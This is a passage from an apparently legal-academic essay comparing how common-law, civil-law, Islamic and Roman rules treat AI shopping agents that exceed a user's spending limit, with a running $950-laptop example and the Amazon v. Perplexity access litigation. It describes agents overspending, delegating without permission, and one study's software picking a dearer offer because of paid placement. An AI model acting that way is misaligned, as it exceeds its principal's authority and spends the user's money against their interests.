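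Later judges softened this, as the Court of Appeal did in *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GMBH* (2025). KSY had agreed to supply Citrosuco with orange pulp wash, a by-product of juice-making, for three years. The contract fixed the price for 400 tonnes a year and left another 800 tonnes a year at an "open price to be fixed" by December of the year before. Citrosuco's need for the wash fell, the parties never fixed the open price, and Citrosuco refused most of the deliveries. The trial judge treated the 800 tonnes as a mere agreement to agree. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because it could imply a reasonable or market price, according to Gowling WLG's *Agreement with open price clause upheld by Court of Appeal*.

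The earlier cases reviewed in the judgment suggest that judges are readier to help businesses that know their trade, have already acted on the deal and plainly thought they had a contract, but less ready to choose among several quite different bargains. In *Scammell and Nephew Ltd v HJ and JG Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords held an agreement to buy on "hire-purchase terms" void for uncertainty because such terms could take many forms. An AI agent's agreement to pay "in instalments", without stating the number, interest or dates, could be void for the same reason.

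### Moving prices, renewals and unread terms

A contract can fix a definite price even when prices change by the second. If the AI agent accepts an offer at $950, the price is $950, even if the page showed $900 a minute earlier. The price is uncertain only if the contract leaves it to be set later, as when a customer agrees to pay the going rate for each hour of cloud computing. Most of the rules above can accommodate that, especially if the rate follows a published formula. AAOIFI's clause 4/2/3 similarly allows the parties to link an agent's fee to an indicator quoted at the start of each period, but it does not establish that a buyer of goods can agree to a floating price.

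Fast-moving prices cause more trouble for the instruction. A duty to pay no more than the market price depends on when the price is measured and which sellers are counted. Software that compares an offer with a price from five minutes ago may overpay without anyone noticing. Experts could also argue afterwards about what the market price was, a dispute that a maximum in dollars avoids.

The total cost of an auto-renewing subscription at a stated monthly price is uncertain, but this seems minor if the customer can leave at the end of any month. The uncertainty is more serious if the seller can charge whatever its current rate is. For a coffee subscription on those terms, the American rule would let the seller set the price in good faith, and German law would require the new price to be equitable.

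Malik treated a gift given with the expectation of something in return as a sale, and Afridi uses this to argue that the features of a transaction matter more than its label. On that reasoning, if customers had to sign up for a paid subscription to get a free trial, the seller could not avoid the *gharar* rules by calling the free month a gift.

An instruction to buy a bag of coffee may not cover a subscription, because the user asked for one purchase and monthly deliveries are hardly accessory to it. Limiting the AI agent's permission to a week might not prevent a subscription either. Under clause 4/4/3 of AAOIFI's standard, an agent appointed for a limited period may start operations whose effects continue afterwards, unless the contract provides otherwise. If its instructions allowed subscriptions, an agent whose permission ran out on Friday could therefore commit the user on Thursday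 to a year of coffee.

Terms that no human has read do not make a contract uncertain, because their content is usually fixed and anyone could look it up. Article 5 of UNCITRAL's Model Law also rules out the argument that a contract fails merely because no person reviewed it. The better argument is that particular terms never became part of the contract. Under article 1119 of the French Civil Code, one party's general conditions bind the other only if the other was made aware of them and accepted them.

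If the software processed all the terms and the user saw none of them, the seller can argue that the software's reading counts as the user's, just as its order does. The user can reply that nobody drew the terms to their attention. The article does not settle the point. A French consumer may have a stronger argument under article 1171, which strikes out a non-negotiable term in a standard-form contract if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, regardless of who read it. That could conceivably apply to a harsh refund clause, but not to the $950, because article 1171 excludes any review of whether the price was adequate.

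Some rules on online orders are also written for a person looking at a screen. Under French article 1127-2, an online contract is valid only if the customer could check the details and the total price, and correct mistakes, before confirming. Under section 312j of the German code, an online consumer contract is formed only if the trader has the consumer explicitly confirm the duty to pay. If the order is placed with a button, the button must be labelled "Order and Pay" or something equally clear. An AI agent can click that button, but it is less clear whether its click counts as the consumer's explicit confirmation. A seller that takes orders directly from software, with no button, would need another way to get that confirmation.

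### Three prompts

"Get me something nice" doesn't specify a kind of thing, a sort or a price. Under article 1468 it is invalid unless it amounts to a general authority, which is arguable. The user may have meant "anything you like" or may have expected the software to guess their tastes. If a court accepted it as a general authority, AAOIFI's rules would require the software to keep to the market price, pay immediately and act in the user's interest. A French court would have to ask whether buying a present or an ornament is an act of management. A common-law court would look at the context, which might make the prompt fairly clear if the user had just mentioned a sister's birthday and a budget of $50.

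"A laptop under $800" is much safer. It includes the kind and a price, which article 1468 allows in place of the sort, although the article's example is a price per roll, not a maximum. The user has left the quality open, so a slow laptop at $400 would probably be within the instruction unless it was plainly unsuitable for someone in the user's position. It is still unclear whether the $800 includes sales tax and delivery, or whether a used laptop is acceptable. Custom may settle these points, but a $790 laptop that costs $850 after tax could easily lead to a dispute, so the *jahala* may not be minor.

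The user in the laptop example named a model and set a maximum of $800. That satisfies even the Majalla's stricter requirements, and the software did not have to guess the price. The user did not mention refunds, so custom or implied authority could fill the gap on that point only. The contract was equally definite, since it covered one known model at $950 with no refund. The user cannot avoid the contract for uncertainty under any of these laws, and has to argue instead that the software exceeded a clear limit.

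### Whether strict rules would defeat useful delegation

People use AI agents partly because they do not know, for example, which laptop they want or what it should cost. A user who had to name the kind, the sort and the price before delegating a purchase would already have done much of the shopping. If vague instructions were invalid, the delegations that save users the most work would have no legal effect, and merchants could rarely be sure that an AI agent's order was binding.

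The Majalla allows a principal to grant general authority, so someone who knows nothing about cloth can expressly leave the choice to the agent. AAOIFI's limits then guard against the worst results without requiring a detailed instruction. The strict rule is therefore much less restrictive than it first appears. It affects people who left the choice open by accident, who are the most likely to be unhappy with what arrives.

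The weakness of this answer is that it depends on a few words. A provider could put "the assistant may buy whatever it thinks fit" in its standard terms and so turn every vague prompt into a general authority that the user had never considered giving. Lord Briggs explained in *Wells v Devani* that statute imposes stricter discipline on professionals who deal with consumers because the common law will enforce a duty to pay that arises from a very brief and informal exchange. Mr Devani lost a third of his commission for failing to give his client the information that the Estate Agents Act required. By the same reasoning, the provider should have to show that the user really chose to give the software such wide discretion.

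Clause 2/2/4 of AAOIFI's standard also allows a middle course, in which the authority takes effect immediately but the agent must go back to the principal before disposing of anything. A user could then ask for "something nice" and leave the search to the software, but would see the vase and its price before anyone paid. This is less convenient, since the software cannot finish the purchase while the user is asleep.

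## What counts as exceeding a mandate, and what becomes of the contract

A definite limit makes it easier to prove that an AI agent overspent. A court still needs a test for less obvious cases and a rule for what happens to the contract, though both are needed only on the agency view. The answers below also assume that the user did nothing to make the merchant think the AI agent could spend more than $800, because such conduct would change the result in several legal systems.

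### Express and implied authority

At common law, an act exceeds the agent's authority if it falls outside both what the principal said and what those words reasonably imply. Under Malaysia's Contracts Act 1950, which follows English law, an agent's express authority can be extended by whatever is necessary or proper to carry out the instruction, and by the circumstances, trade custom and the parties' conduct (Yaacob, *Is Fudhuli (Unauthorised Agent) Contract Valid in the Eyes of English Law?*). An AI agent told to buy a laptop can therefore presumably give the merchant a delivery address and accept ordinary terms of sale.

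Implied authority does not override an express limit. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, part of an online collection of principles of international commercial law, extends authority to all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purpose, unless there are clear signs that the principal meant to grant less. A maximum of $800 is a clear sign, so the limit holds even if the agent can only get the laptop by spending more.

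The refund terms are harder to judge because the user didn't mention them. If most sellers of new laptops accept returns, custom suggests that the agent should not have given up the right to return this one without asking. If discounted laptops are often sold without refunds, the agent could perhaps accept those terms for a discount, but this laptop cost more than the market price.

The English case of *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901) had similar facts. As Yaacob describes it, a company authorized an agent to buy wheat at a certain price. The agent paid more, buying in his own name but intending the wheat for the company. The company agreed to take it at the higher price but then failed to do so, and the court held that the company was not liable to the seller. Under the rules on approval, the company's later agreement did not help the seller because the agent had never mentioned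 a principal. Shopping software usually orders in the customer's name, so merchants are less likely to have this problem.

### Wrong thing, wrong price, wrong time

The Majalla tests for excess mostly through examples. Article 1470 covers an agent who buys a different kind of thing, and under article 1471, an agent who is asked for a ram but buys a sheep keeps the sheep. Article 1472 deals with things that change after the instruction. If someone has since built on a piece of land, the agent can no longer buy it for the principal, but a house that has only gained some plaster or another wall is still the same house. By that reasoning, an AI agent could probably still buy a used laptop after the seller replaced the battery, but not after the seller bundled it into a home-office package.

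Article 1479 gives an example about price that is close to the laptop purchase. A principal tells an agent to buy a certain house for ten thousand piastres. If the agent pays more, the principal owes nothing and the house belongs to the agent. The article allows no margin, so $801 would exceed the user's limit just as $950 does.

If the principal names no price, article 1482 lets the agent pay the estimated value or slightly more. (The English translation calls the overpayment "misrepresentation", but the rule concerns the gap between price and value.) For ordinary merchandise, article 165 treats a gap of one-twentieth or more as flagrant. The $50 gap between the laptop's price and its market value is just over that, so the agent would have exceeded its authority even if the user had never mentioned $800. Saudi Arabia's *Civil Transactions Law* (2023), which draws on Islamic law, is stricter.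 Under article 490, an agent given no price may not pay more than the market price.

An agent can also exceed its mandate by paying in the wrong form. Under Article 1483 of the Majalla, an instruction to buy means an instruction to pay money, so an agent who swaps other property for the goods has bought them for itself. An AI agent that traded in the user's old phone to lower the price would exceed its mandate in the same way.

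In article 1484 of the Majalla, a principal asks in spring for a goat-hair cloak, which the agent should understand as a cloak for the coming summer. If the agent buys it after that summer or in the following spring, the cloak belongs to the agent. The case matters for price-watching software, which can keep an order open for months. Someone who asks in June for an air conditioner once it costs less than $200 probably doesn't want one in December. An expiry date would settle the point, but the Majalla also protects a principal who didn't set one.

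An agent who buys too little does not always breach the mandate. Under article 1480, it depends on whether dividing the thing spoils it. An agent who buys half a roll of cloth keeps it, while one who buys three measures of corn instead of six has bought them for the principal. Similarly, half an order of printer paper is still useful, but one earbud is not. Article 1481 applies a similar idea to purpose, so an agent who buys cloth too short for the cloak the principal wanted also keeps it.

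### When a departure helps the principal

Under Article 1479, an agent does not contravene the mandate by departing from it in a way that benefits the principal more, such as buying the ten-thousand-piastre house for nine thousand. The article also allows an agent told to pay cash to buy on credit, presumably because the principal keeps the money longer, but an agent told to buy on credit may not pay cash. AAOIFI's clause 5/2, as reproduced by IM Research, likewise does not count acts that serve the principal's interest, such as buying at a lower price, as breach.

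Article 1470 sets the limit by letting the principal refuse a different kind of thing from the one requested, "however much more advantageous" it may be. If a user asks an AI agent for a laptop and it buys a $1,200 tablet on sale for $700, the user can refuse the tablet even though it is a very good bargain.

The code gives no reason for treating price and kind so differently. A likely reason is that almost everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing, but only the principal can judge whether a different thing is better. The distinction seems particularly useful for software, because without it a higher review score might justify any substitution.

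Sohail Zubairi, an adviser on Islamic finance, takes the broader view in a column for Islamic Finance News that a purchase in breach of any term binds the principal if it benefits them. Zubairi considers the agent's intention and sincerity the core issue. That is hard to reconcile with article 1470, which includes neither in its test. It would also be difficult to apply to an AI agent, since a court would have to decide what, if anything, the software intended and whether it was sincere.

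Some departures help the principal in one way and hurt in another, such as buying a cheaper laptop that cannot be returned. Article 486 of the Saudi law allows departures that bring the principal a greater benefit, unless the principal intended the limits themselves. A user who asked for a refundable ticket at $500 could use that exception to reject a non-refundable one at $400. The $950 laptop involves no such trade-off, because the price and the refund terms were both worse for the user.

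### Passing the task to another agent

An AI agent may hand part of a job to other software, for example by finding the laptop itself and leaving the checkout to another company's agent. Article 1466 of the Majalla forbids an agent to appoint another agent unless the principal has authorized the appointment or told the agent to act as it thinks fit. AAOIFI's clause 6/4 also requires permission. A laptop bought for $790 could therefore still fall outside the mandate if the first agent had no permission to delegate the purchase.

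The phrase that let the agent choose any cloth therefore also lets it choose a helper. But a user who types "handle it however you like" is probably thinking about the laptop, not about which companies will receive a payment credential.

A validly appointed second agent acts for the principal, not the first agent, so under article 1466 its authority survives the first agent's removal or death. AAOIFI agrees and adds that the principal can dismiss the second agent directly. Under article 489 of the Saudi law, however, dismissing the first agent also dismisses the second.

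The difference would matter to someone who deletes a shopping assistant while a separate checkout agent still has permission to pay. Under the Majalla, the user would also have to cancel the checkout agent's permission, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't know it exists. The Saudi rule is safer for ordinary users. But when the principal has let the first agent choose a sub-agent, the same article makes the first agent liable only for choosing badly or for harm caused by its own instructions.

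Some transfers of work inside an AI system do not appoint a subagent. When a provider splits a task among several copies of the same model, this looks more like one agent organizing its work. It is probably better to treat a transfer as an appointment only when it gives another company's software the power to spend the user's money.

### Buying from a seller that pays the provider

An agent can obey every stated limit and still misuse its position. The clearest case is an agent who is supposed to buy for the principal but sells the principal its own property. Article 1488 of the Majalla makes that sale invalid. AAOIFI's clause 6/1/2 extends the ban to the agent's children under guardianship and to a partner in the same contract, and clause 6/1/3 bars an agent from acting for both sides.

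European codes have similar rules but let the principal consent. Section 181 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, bars agents from contracting with themselves or acting for both parties, unless they have permission or are only performing an existing obligation. Article 1161 of the French code, as Cartwright and colleagues translate it, bars an individual's representative from contracting with that individual on its own behalf or also representing a party with conflicting interests. A contract that breaks this rule is a nullity unless legislation allows it or the individual has authorized or ratified it.

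These rules would apply to a marketplace whose shopping agent picks the marketplace's own stock, provided a court treated the company as the legal agent. If only the software counts as the agent, it has sold nothing of its own, so the court could apply the rules only by also considering the company that profits.

Section 181 and article 1161 may not apply to paid placement, where a seller pays the provider to favour its offers. Riedl and Desai's software passed over a $425 offer for one at $450 because of such a deal, but it did not buy from its own provider. A provider also does not necessarily represent every seller that pays it.

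Article 1157 of the French code is more promising. When a representative abuses its authority to the principal's detriment, the principal can have the contract annulled if the third party knew of the abuse or could not have been unaware of it. The merchant knows that it paid for placement, but it may not know that the user had a cheaper offer available, and it could argue that paying for a better position in a list is ordinary advertising.

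Article 491 of the Saudi law applies regardless of what the merchant knew. Without the principal's authorization, an agent may not buy property from its parents, children or spouse, or from anyone else if dealing with that person would bring the agent a gain or spare it a loss. That wording could cover a seller who pays the agent a commission. Zubairi is more lenient in another column for Islamic Finance News, and sees no harm in an agent with open discretion dealing with friends and relatives at the market price. But a market-price test would miss a lot of paid placement, because $450 may be a normal price for something that another shop sells for $425.

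Where consent cures the conflict, a provider will probably point to its terms of service as evidence that the user consented. A sentence saying that the company may receive commissions discloses the conflict, but it is weaker evidence that the user agreed to pay $25 more because of it.

### Void, voidable and suspended contracts

A void contract has no effect from the start, and approval cannot make it valid. A voidable contract is valid until someone entitled to set it aside does so, and a suspended contract has no effect until the right person approves it. The distinction matters most when the user does nothing. Unless the law treats silence as approval, a user who ignores the $950 purchase is bound by the contract if it is voidable, but not if it is void or suspended.

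The common law usually describes an unauthorized contract as not binding on the principal. Trans-Lex states the same rule for international commerce, with exceptions for apparent authority and ratification. German law reaches much the same result under section 177, which makes the contract's effect depend on the principal's ratification. Section 142, by contrast, covers voidable transactions and treats them as void from the outset, but only after someone avoids them.

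Article 1156 of the French code gives each side a different remedy. An act beyond the representative's authority has no effect against the principal unless the third party legitimately believed that the representative had authority for it. A third party who did not know about the excess can also invoke the contract's nullity, which a court must declare unless the parties agree on it. A merchant could therefore ask to undo the sale only if it did not know about the $800 limit. Neither side can use these remedies once the user ratifies the purchase.

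Islamic jurists disagree about whether a contract is valid when made by a *fuduli*, a person who acts for someone else without authority. Yaacob reports that the Hanafi and Maliki schools treat the contract as dependent on the owner's approval, while the Shafi'i, Hanbali and Zahiri schools consider it invalid. The Shafi'i and Hanbali traditions also contain an opinion, though, that approval can make the contract effective.

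An agent who exceeds a mandate, unlike a *fuduli*, had some authority to begin with. Under AAOIFI's clause 6/3/1, if this agent's breach does not serve the principal's interest, the principal may "maintain the contract or declare it invalid". That wording suggests a voidable contract, which would bind a user who said nothing. But the clause also refers to the standard's rules on the *fuduli*, under which the owner has to approve the contract before it takes effect. Requiring approval here too protects the user better and fits those rules, though the drafting leaves room for argument.

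### Why purchases and sales have different rules

The Majalla follows the Hanafi school, but it suspends only some of the contracts that exceed a mandate. Under article 1495, if an agent sells for less than the price the principal set, the sale awaits the principal's ratification, and if the agent has already delivered the goods, the principal can make the agent cover the loss. But if an agent buys for more than the set price, the goods immediately become the agent's own under article 1479.

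The code gives no reason for the difference, but it makes practical sense. If an agent overpays for a house, the agent can become the buyer, and the seller still gets the agreed price. But an agent who sells the principal's watch for too little can't become the seller, because the agent doesn't own the watch, so the sale fails unless the owner approves it. Zubairi describes the same distinction in Islamic Finance News, where the excessive purchase goes to the agent's account and the unauthorized sale remains pending.

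The Saudi law treats over-price purchases and under-price sales more alike. Under article 492, an over-price purchase becomes the agent's own only if the principal does not ratify it, and a principal who does ratify can still claim compensation from the agent. Under article 494, an under-price sale is unenforceable against the principal unless the buyer acted in good faith.

The Saudi rule helps a user who is annoyed about the $950 but wants the laptop, because the user can adopt the purchase. Under the Majalla, the laptop already belongs to the agent, so the user would apparently need to buy it from the agent in a new sale.

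### A Roman argument about overspending

Roman jurists argued over whether an agent who paid more for property than the principal had authorized could recover the authorized amount. The best-known account comes from Gaius, a law teacher of the second century AD, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. In his example, a principal asks an agent to buy an estate for 100,000 sesterces, and the agent pays 150,000. According to Gaius, the agent has no claim against the principal, even if the agent offers to hand over the estate for 100,000.

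Gaius attributes this answer to Sabinus and Cassius, who belonged to the Sabinians, one of the two rival schools of Roman jurists. The other school, the Proculians, let the agent recover the authorized 100,000 and lose only the rest. The Proculian answer looks more sensible at first, since the principal gets the estate at the price they were willing to pay.

Kacprzak (2017), however, defends the Sabinian answer well in *Excess of Mandate and the Alleged Strictness of the Sabinians*. If nobody would sell for 100,000, the agent no longer had to carry out the mandate and was free to buy the estate personally. The agent could then wait to see how the purchase turned out, keep the estate if it was good, and pass it to the principal if it was not. Kacprzak illustrates the danger with Cicero's stories of a house that proved unhealthy and another that the augurs, Rome's official interpreters of omens,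 had ordered the owner to demolish.

The jurist Paulus recorded a similar argument, that it would be unfair to let the agent force the principal to take the estate when the principal could not force the agent to hand it over. Kacprzak adds that the principal had clearly refused to pay more and had not asked for a favour. An agent who bought at a higher price anyway acted at their own risk, even if they had always meant to pay the difference themselves.

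The Proculians' view eventually prevailed. A passage in the sixth-century Digest attributed to Gaius himself calls it the kinder one, and Siklosi (2022) concludes that the emperor Justinian's law clearly adopted it, so the agent bore only the extra cost.

The Sabinian worry could apply again if a provider bought goods with its own money and billed users later. After paying $950 for the laptop, the provider could watch the market for a week, then sell the laptop elsewhere if the price rose or charge the user $800 if it fell. In most purchases today, the user's card has already been charged, so the user is the one asking for money back. By analogy, the user would keep the laptop and have a claim for $150 under the Proculian view, but could reject the laptop and claim the whole $950 under the Sabinian view.

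### The $950 laptop under each rule

The table treats the AI agent as if it were a human agent who could own the laptop, and leaves out any claim based on appearances.

| Rule | Before the user responds | Can the user adopt the purchase? | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | Not binding on the user | Yes | The merchant cannot claim the price from the user |
| German Civil Code, section 177 | Suspended | Yes | The contract never takes effect |
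| French Civil Code, article 1156 | Unenforceable against the user; an unaware merchant can seek annulment | Yes | It stays unenforceable against the user |
| Hanafi and Maliki schools on the *fuduli* | Suspended | Yes | The contract does not bind the user |
| Shafi'i and Hanbali schools, main view | Void | No, a new contract is necessary | Nothing changes |
| Majalla, article 1479 | The laptop belongs to the agent | Apparently only by buying it from the agent | Nothing changes |
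| AAOIFI, clause 6/3/1 | Probably suspended | Yes | The agent may have to take over the purchase |
| Saudi law, article 492 | Awaits the user's decision | Yes, and the user can claim compensation | The agent is the buyer |
| Roman law, Sabinians | The agent bears the purchase | Only by a new decision to take it | The agent recovers nothing |
| Roman law, Proculians | The agent bears the extra $150 | Yes, for $800 | The agent can still claim $800 in return for the laptop |

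Most of these rules protect a user who doesn't want the laptop at $950. The Proculian rule protects the user less, because someone who no longer wants the laptop at all must still take it at the original limit. The rules differ more for a user who does want it at $950. If the contract is void or has already passed to the agent, the user has nothing to approve.

### When the agent cannot own the laptop

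The Majalla and the Saudi law both use the agent as a substitute buyer when a purchase exceeds the mandate. AAOIFI does the same in clause 8/2, which binds an unauthorized agent to a contract the owner rejects if the agent did not disclose the lack of authority when making it. A human agent can then own the goods and owe the merchant the price, but software cannot own property or owe a debt.

When an agent buys expressly for the principal, article 1461 of the Majalla gives the rights under the contract to the principal and treats the agent like a messenger. Shopping software typically enters the user's name, card and address, so the merchant believes it is selling to the user. Moving the purchase to the software would give the merchant a buyer it had not accepted.

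A court could put the provider in the agent's place, which would be the closest modern equivalent of article 1479. If the provider then resold the laptop at the market price, it would lose $50 plus the cost of reselling. But the merchant did not agree to sell to the provider, so the court would need a reason to treat the provider as the substitute buyer, such as legislation or the provider's own terms.

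If nobody takes the agent's place, it is better to treat the purchase as suspended, as German law does. A user who refused it would have to return the laptop and could ask for the $950 back. The merchant could not defeat that claim merely by citing the no-refund term, because the term is part of a contract that never bound the user.

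## When a merchant may rely on appearances

A merchant can sometimes hold the user to a $950 purchase even though the AI agent had permission to spend only $800. At common law the merchant has to prove apparent authority, which depends on what the user led the merchant to believe. French law has a similar exception for a merchant who legitimately believed the agent had authority. AAOIFI's standard for Islamic finance seems to give appearances much less weight.

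### What the merchant has to prove

Apparent authority has three elements. The principal must have said or done something, which lawyers call a manifestation, that suggested the agent had authority. The third party must have reasonably believed that the agent had authority, and must have relied on that belief in making the deal.

The American Restatement requires the merchant's belief that the agent has authority to be traceable to the principal, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorized. If the shopping software sends the merchant a message that its user has approved $950, that message alone does not bind the user. It might if the user had already told the merchant to trust the software's messages.

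The merchant can point to the laptop it shipped as evidence of reliance, but the user could object that nobody at the shop believed anything about an agent, since many online checkouts accept any order with a working card. That objection would defeat most automated sales, so courts are unlikely to accept it. A court could instead infer the merchant's belief from how it programmed its checkout, just as the drafters of the American electronic transactions act inferred intention from programming.

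Under article 1156 of the French Civil Code, a third party's legitimate belief in an agent's authority can rest "in particular" on the principal's conduct or declarations. The words "in particular" leave room for other circumstances, such as the customs of a trade. A French merchant may therefore find it slightly easier to prove such a belief than an American one, who must trace the belief to the user.

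### What a connected card or account shows

Most users of shopping software never communicate with the merchant directly. They connect a card to the provider's app, and the merchant later receives a name, a delivery address and a payment that clears. This suggests that the user allowed someone to pay, but the merchant learns little about any spending limit.

A seller can tell from the job title "vice president of operations" roughly what that person buys for a company, but there is no settled expectation yet about what an AI agent with a card may buy. A court might start by assuming that someone who hands over a card for shopping allows ordinary purchases. That assumption would help a merchant who sold the agent one laptop at $950 much more than one who sold it twenty.

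If the software doesn't identify itself, the merchant probably thinks it is dealing with the user, and so has no belief about an agent's authority. The merchant could argue that the order was the user's own act, or ask the court to extend the rules on appearances to people who hand over the means of ordering in their name. The extension seems fair when the user chose to give the software that access and the merchant had no sign that software was involved.

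An account with the merchant can be better evidence, especially if it has an order history. If the software has already placed several orders between $700 and $1,100 through the account, and the user paid for them without complaint, the merchant has good reason to expect that a $950 order is acceptable to the user. A history of $20 grocery orders would not support the same conclusion.

A signed credential can show the merchant the software's spending limit, but a badly chosen limit may hurt the user. Suppose the user tells the software to spend at most $800 but sets the credential's cap at $1,000 to leave room for tax and delivery. A merchant that sees only the $1,000 cap can argue that the user told it the software could spend that much.

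When a merchant's own chatbot makes a promise to a customer, the merchant has created the appearance of authority, because it chose the software, put it on its website and invited customers to use it. A customer who accepts a $50 discount from a shop's chatbot can rely on that appearance, unless the offer is absurd or the shop has clearly warned that the chatbot cannot change prices. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* reached a similar result through the law of negligent misrepresentation. The laptop merchant has a weaker argument, because the user did not design the shopping software or invite the merchant to trust it.

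### Limits the merchant knows about

A merchant that knows about the $800 limit cannot reasonably believe that the software is authorized to spend $950, no matter how trustworthy the software looks or how many earlier orders went through.

Deciding what a merchant knows is harder when software handles the sale. If the order includes a limit on the agent's authority in a standard field and the merchant's checkout ignores that field, a court should probably treat the merchant as knowing the limit, since the merchant received the information and chose not to read it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a limit that appears only in the user's chat with the provider, because the merchant has no access to the chat.

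Suspicious circumstances can also make a merchant's belief in an agent's authority unreasonable. A price slightly above the market is not suspicious, since merchants cannot be expected to ask customers why they did not shop around, but an order for forty identical laptops to a home address might be. The merchant in the laptop purchase had no such warning, so its difficulty is proving that the user created an appearance of authority.

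Under Article 1158 of the French code, a third party who doubts a representative's authority to make a contract can write to the principal beforehand and ask for confirmation within a reasonable time. The letter must state that if the principal doesn't reply in time, the law will treat the representative as authorized.

A merchant could therefore write to the user, "Your AI agent wants to buy this laptop for $950. Please confirm by Friday." If the user ignored the message, the merchant could complete the sale as if the software had authority. This assumes that a French court would treat the software as a representative, or at least apply the article by analogy.

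The procedure was designed for slower deals. Giving the user a few days to respond would defeat much of the point of an automatic purchase, but a ten-minute deadline would hardly be reasonable if the user is asleep. The request could also go to an inbox that the AI agent manages. If the agent archived or answered it, the user would have a good argument that the merchant had never really asked them. A merchant could avoid this by using a channel that the agent cannot control, such as a confirmation in the user's banking app.

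### Appearances in Islamic finance

Clause 8/1 of AAOIFI's agency standard, in the English text reproduced by IM Research, applies the *fuduli* rules "even when the acts of a real owner makes him appear an agent". Read literally, this is the opposite of apparent authority, because the contract still needs the owner's approval even if the owner's conduct misled the merchant.

The literal reading may go too far, however. Clause 2/2/2 of the same standard lets people appoint an agent by any act that custom regards as delegation, including a message or a gesture. If custom treats linking an AI agent to a shop account as permission for ordinary shopping, the user has created a real agency. Clause 8/1 would then matter only when the owner's conduct did not amount to delegation but still misled somebody.

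It is also unclear whether the clause covers an agent who had some authority and exceeded it. The clause describes a person who is not an agent at all, while the AI agent had permission to buy the laptop for $800. But the standard's clause on breach refers to the *fuduli* rules, which suggests that they also cover agents who exceed their authority.

Clause 8/1 is harsher on merchants when the agent is software, because they cannot fall back on the *fuduli* as a substitute buyer.

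Saudi Arabia's Civil Transactions Law gives good faith more weight, both in its rule on under-price sales and in article 92. In the translation by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, article 92 binds the principal to a contract if neither the agent nor the other party knew that the agency had ended. Neither rule covers a purchase above the agent's limit, but together they show that a modern code drawing on Islamic law can protect people who relied on authority the agent did not have.

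### After the user withdraws permission

Suppose the user removes the AI agent's permission in the provider's app on Monday, and the agent orders a laptop on Tuesday with a credential that still works. The agent no longer has actual authority, but the merchant may have had no way to know that. At common law, apparent authority can therefore last until the merchant has reason to know the permission has ended.

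The German Civil Code has detailed rules on this in sections 170 to 173. They depend on how the third party learned of the authority:

| How the third party learned of the authority | When it ends for that third party |
|---|---|
| The principal granted it by a declaration to the third party (section 170) | When the principal notifies the third party |
| The principal announced it to the third party or the public (section 171) | When the principal withdraws the announcement in the same way |
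| The agent presented a written authorization from the principal (section 172) | When the agent returns the document or the principal has it declared invalid |

Under section 173, a third party who knew or should have known that the authority had ended cannot rely on these rules.

A user who linked the AI agent through the merchant's own website would therefore need to unlink it there, since changing a setting in the provider's app does not notify the merchant. A signed credential resembles the written authorization, but the code was written for documents that an agent can hand back, and returning a digital file achieves little if copies remain. A register of cancelled credentials would be a better equivalent, because a merchant that failed to check it should have known about the cancellation.

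These rules preserve only the authority that the user originally communicated. If the merchant had received a credential limited to $800, the user's failure to cancel it would not give the AI agent power to spend $950.

Article 92 of the Saudi law is narrower because the agent must also be unaware that the agency has ended. This requirement is awkward to apply to software. If the user cancelled in the app but a task that was already running never received the update, a court would have to decide whether the agent knew. It would be more sensible to ask what the provider knew, but the merchant's claim would then usually fail because the provider would know about a cancellation in its app. A German merchant could still win, because under section 173 only what the third party knew or should have known matters.

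AAOIFI's clause 7/1/2 requires a principal who dismisses an agent to inform the agent, but it does not mention merchants. Under clause 7/1/3, the agency also ends if the principal performs the task personally. A user might ask software to buy a laptop, then buy one in a shop and forget to tell the software, which orders a second. Under AAOIFI's rules, the software had no authority to place that order. If a Saudi court also treated the agency as having ended, article 92 could still make the user pay for both laptops, because neither the software nor the second merchant knew about the first purchase.

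### When the merchant refuses to deal with AI agents

A merchant does not have to accept an AI agent's order, even if the user has clearly permitted it. Amazon has tested this in a lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

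Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have temporarily kept the assistant out of Amazon's store. The law firm Cooley concluded in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that a user's consent might not be enough once the website's operator has expressly revoked access.

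That view had precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had voluntarily shared their credentials, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. But the same court paused the order against Perplexity before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

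The Ninth Circuit then vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the assistant was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

The software's design was important to this result. Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ for an AI agent that contacts a website directly from its provider's servers.

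The judges did not decide that a user's permission overrides a merchant's refusal. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they considered who had accessed the site rather than whether Perplexity had authorization. The appeals court lifted the district court's order without setting a general rule about conflicting permissions. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims.

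In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective. Ropes & Gray describe how hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn, won an appeal under the anti-hacking statute but later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

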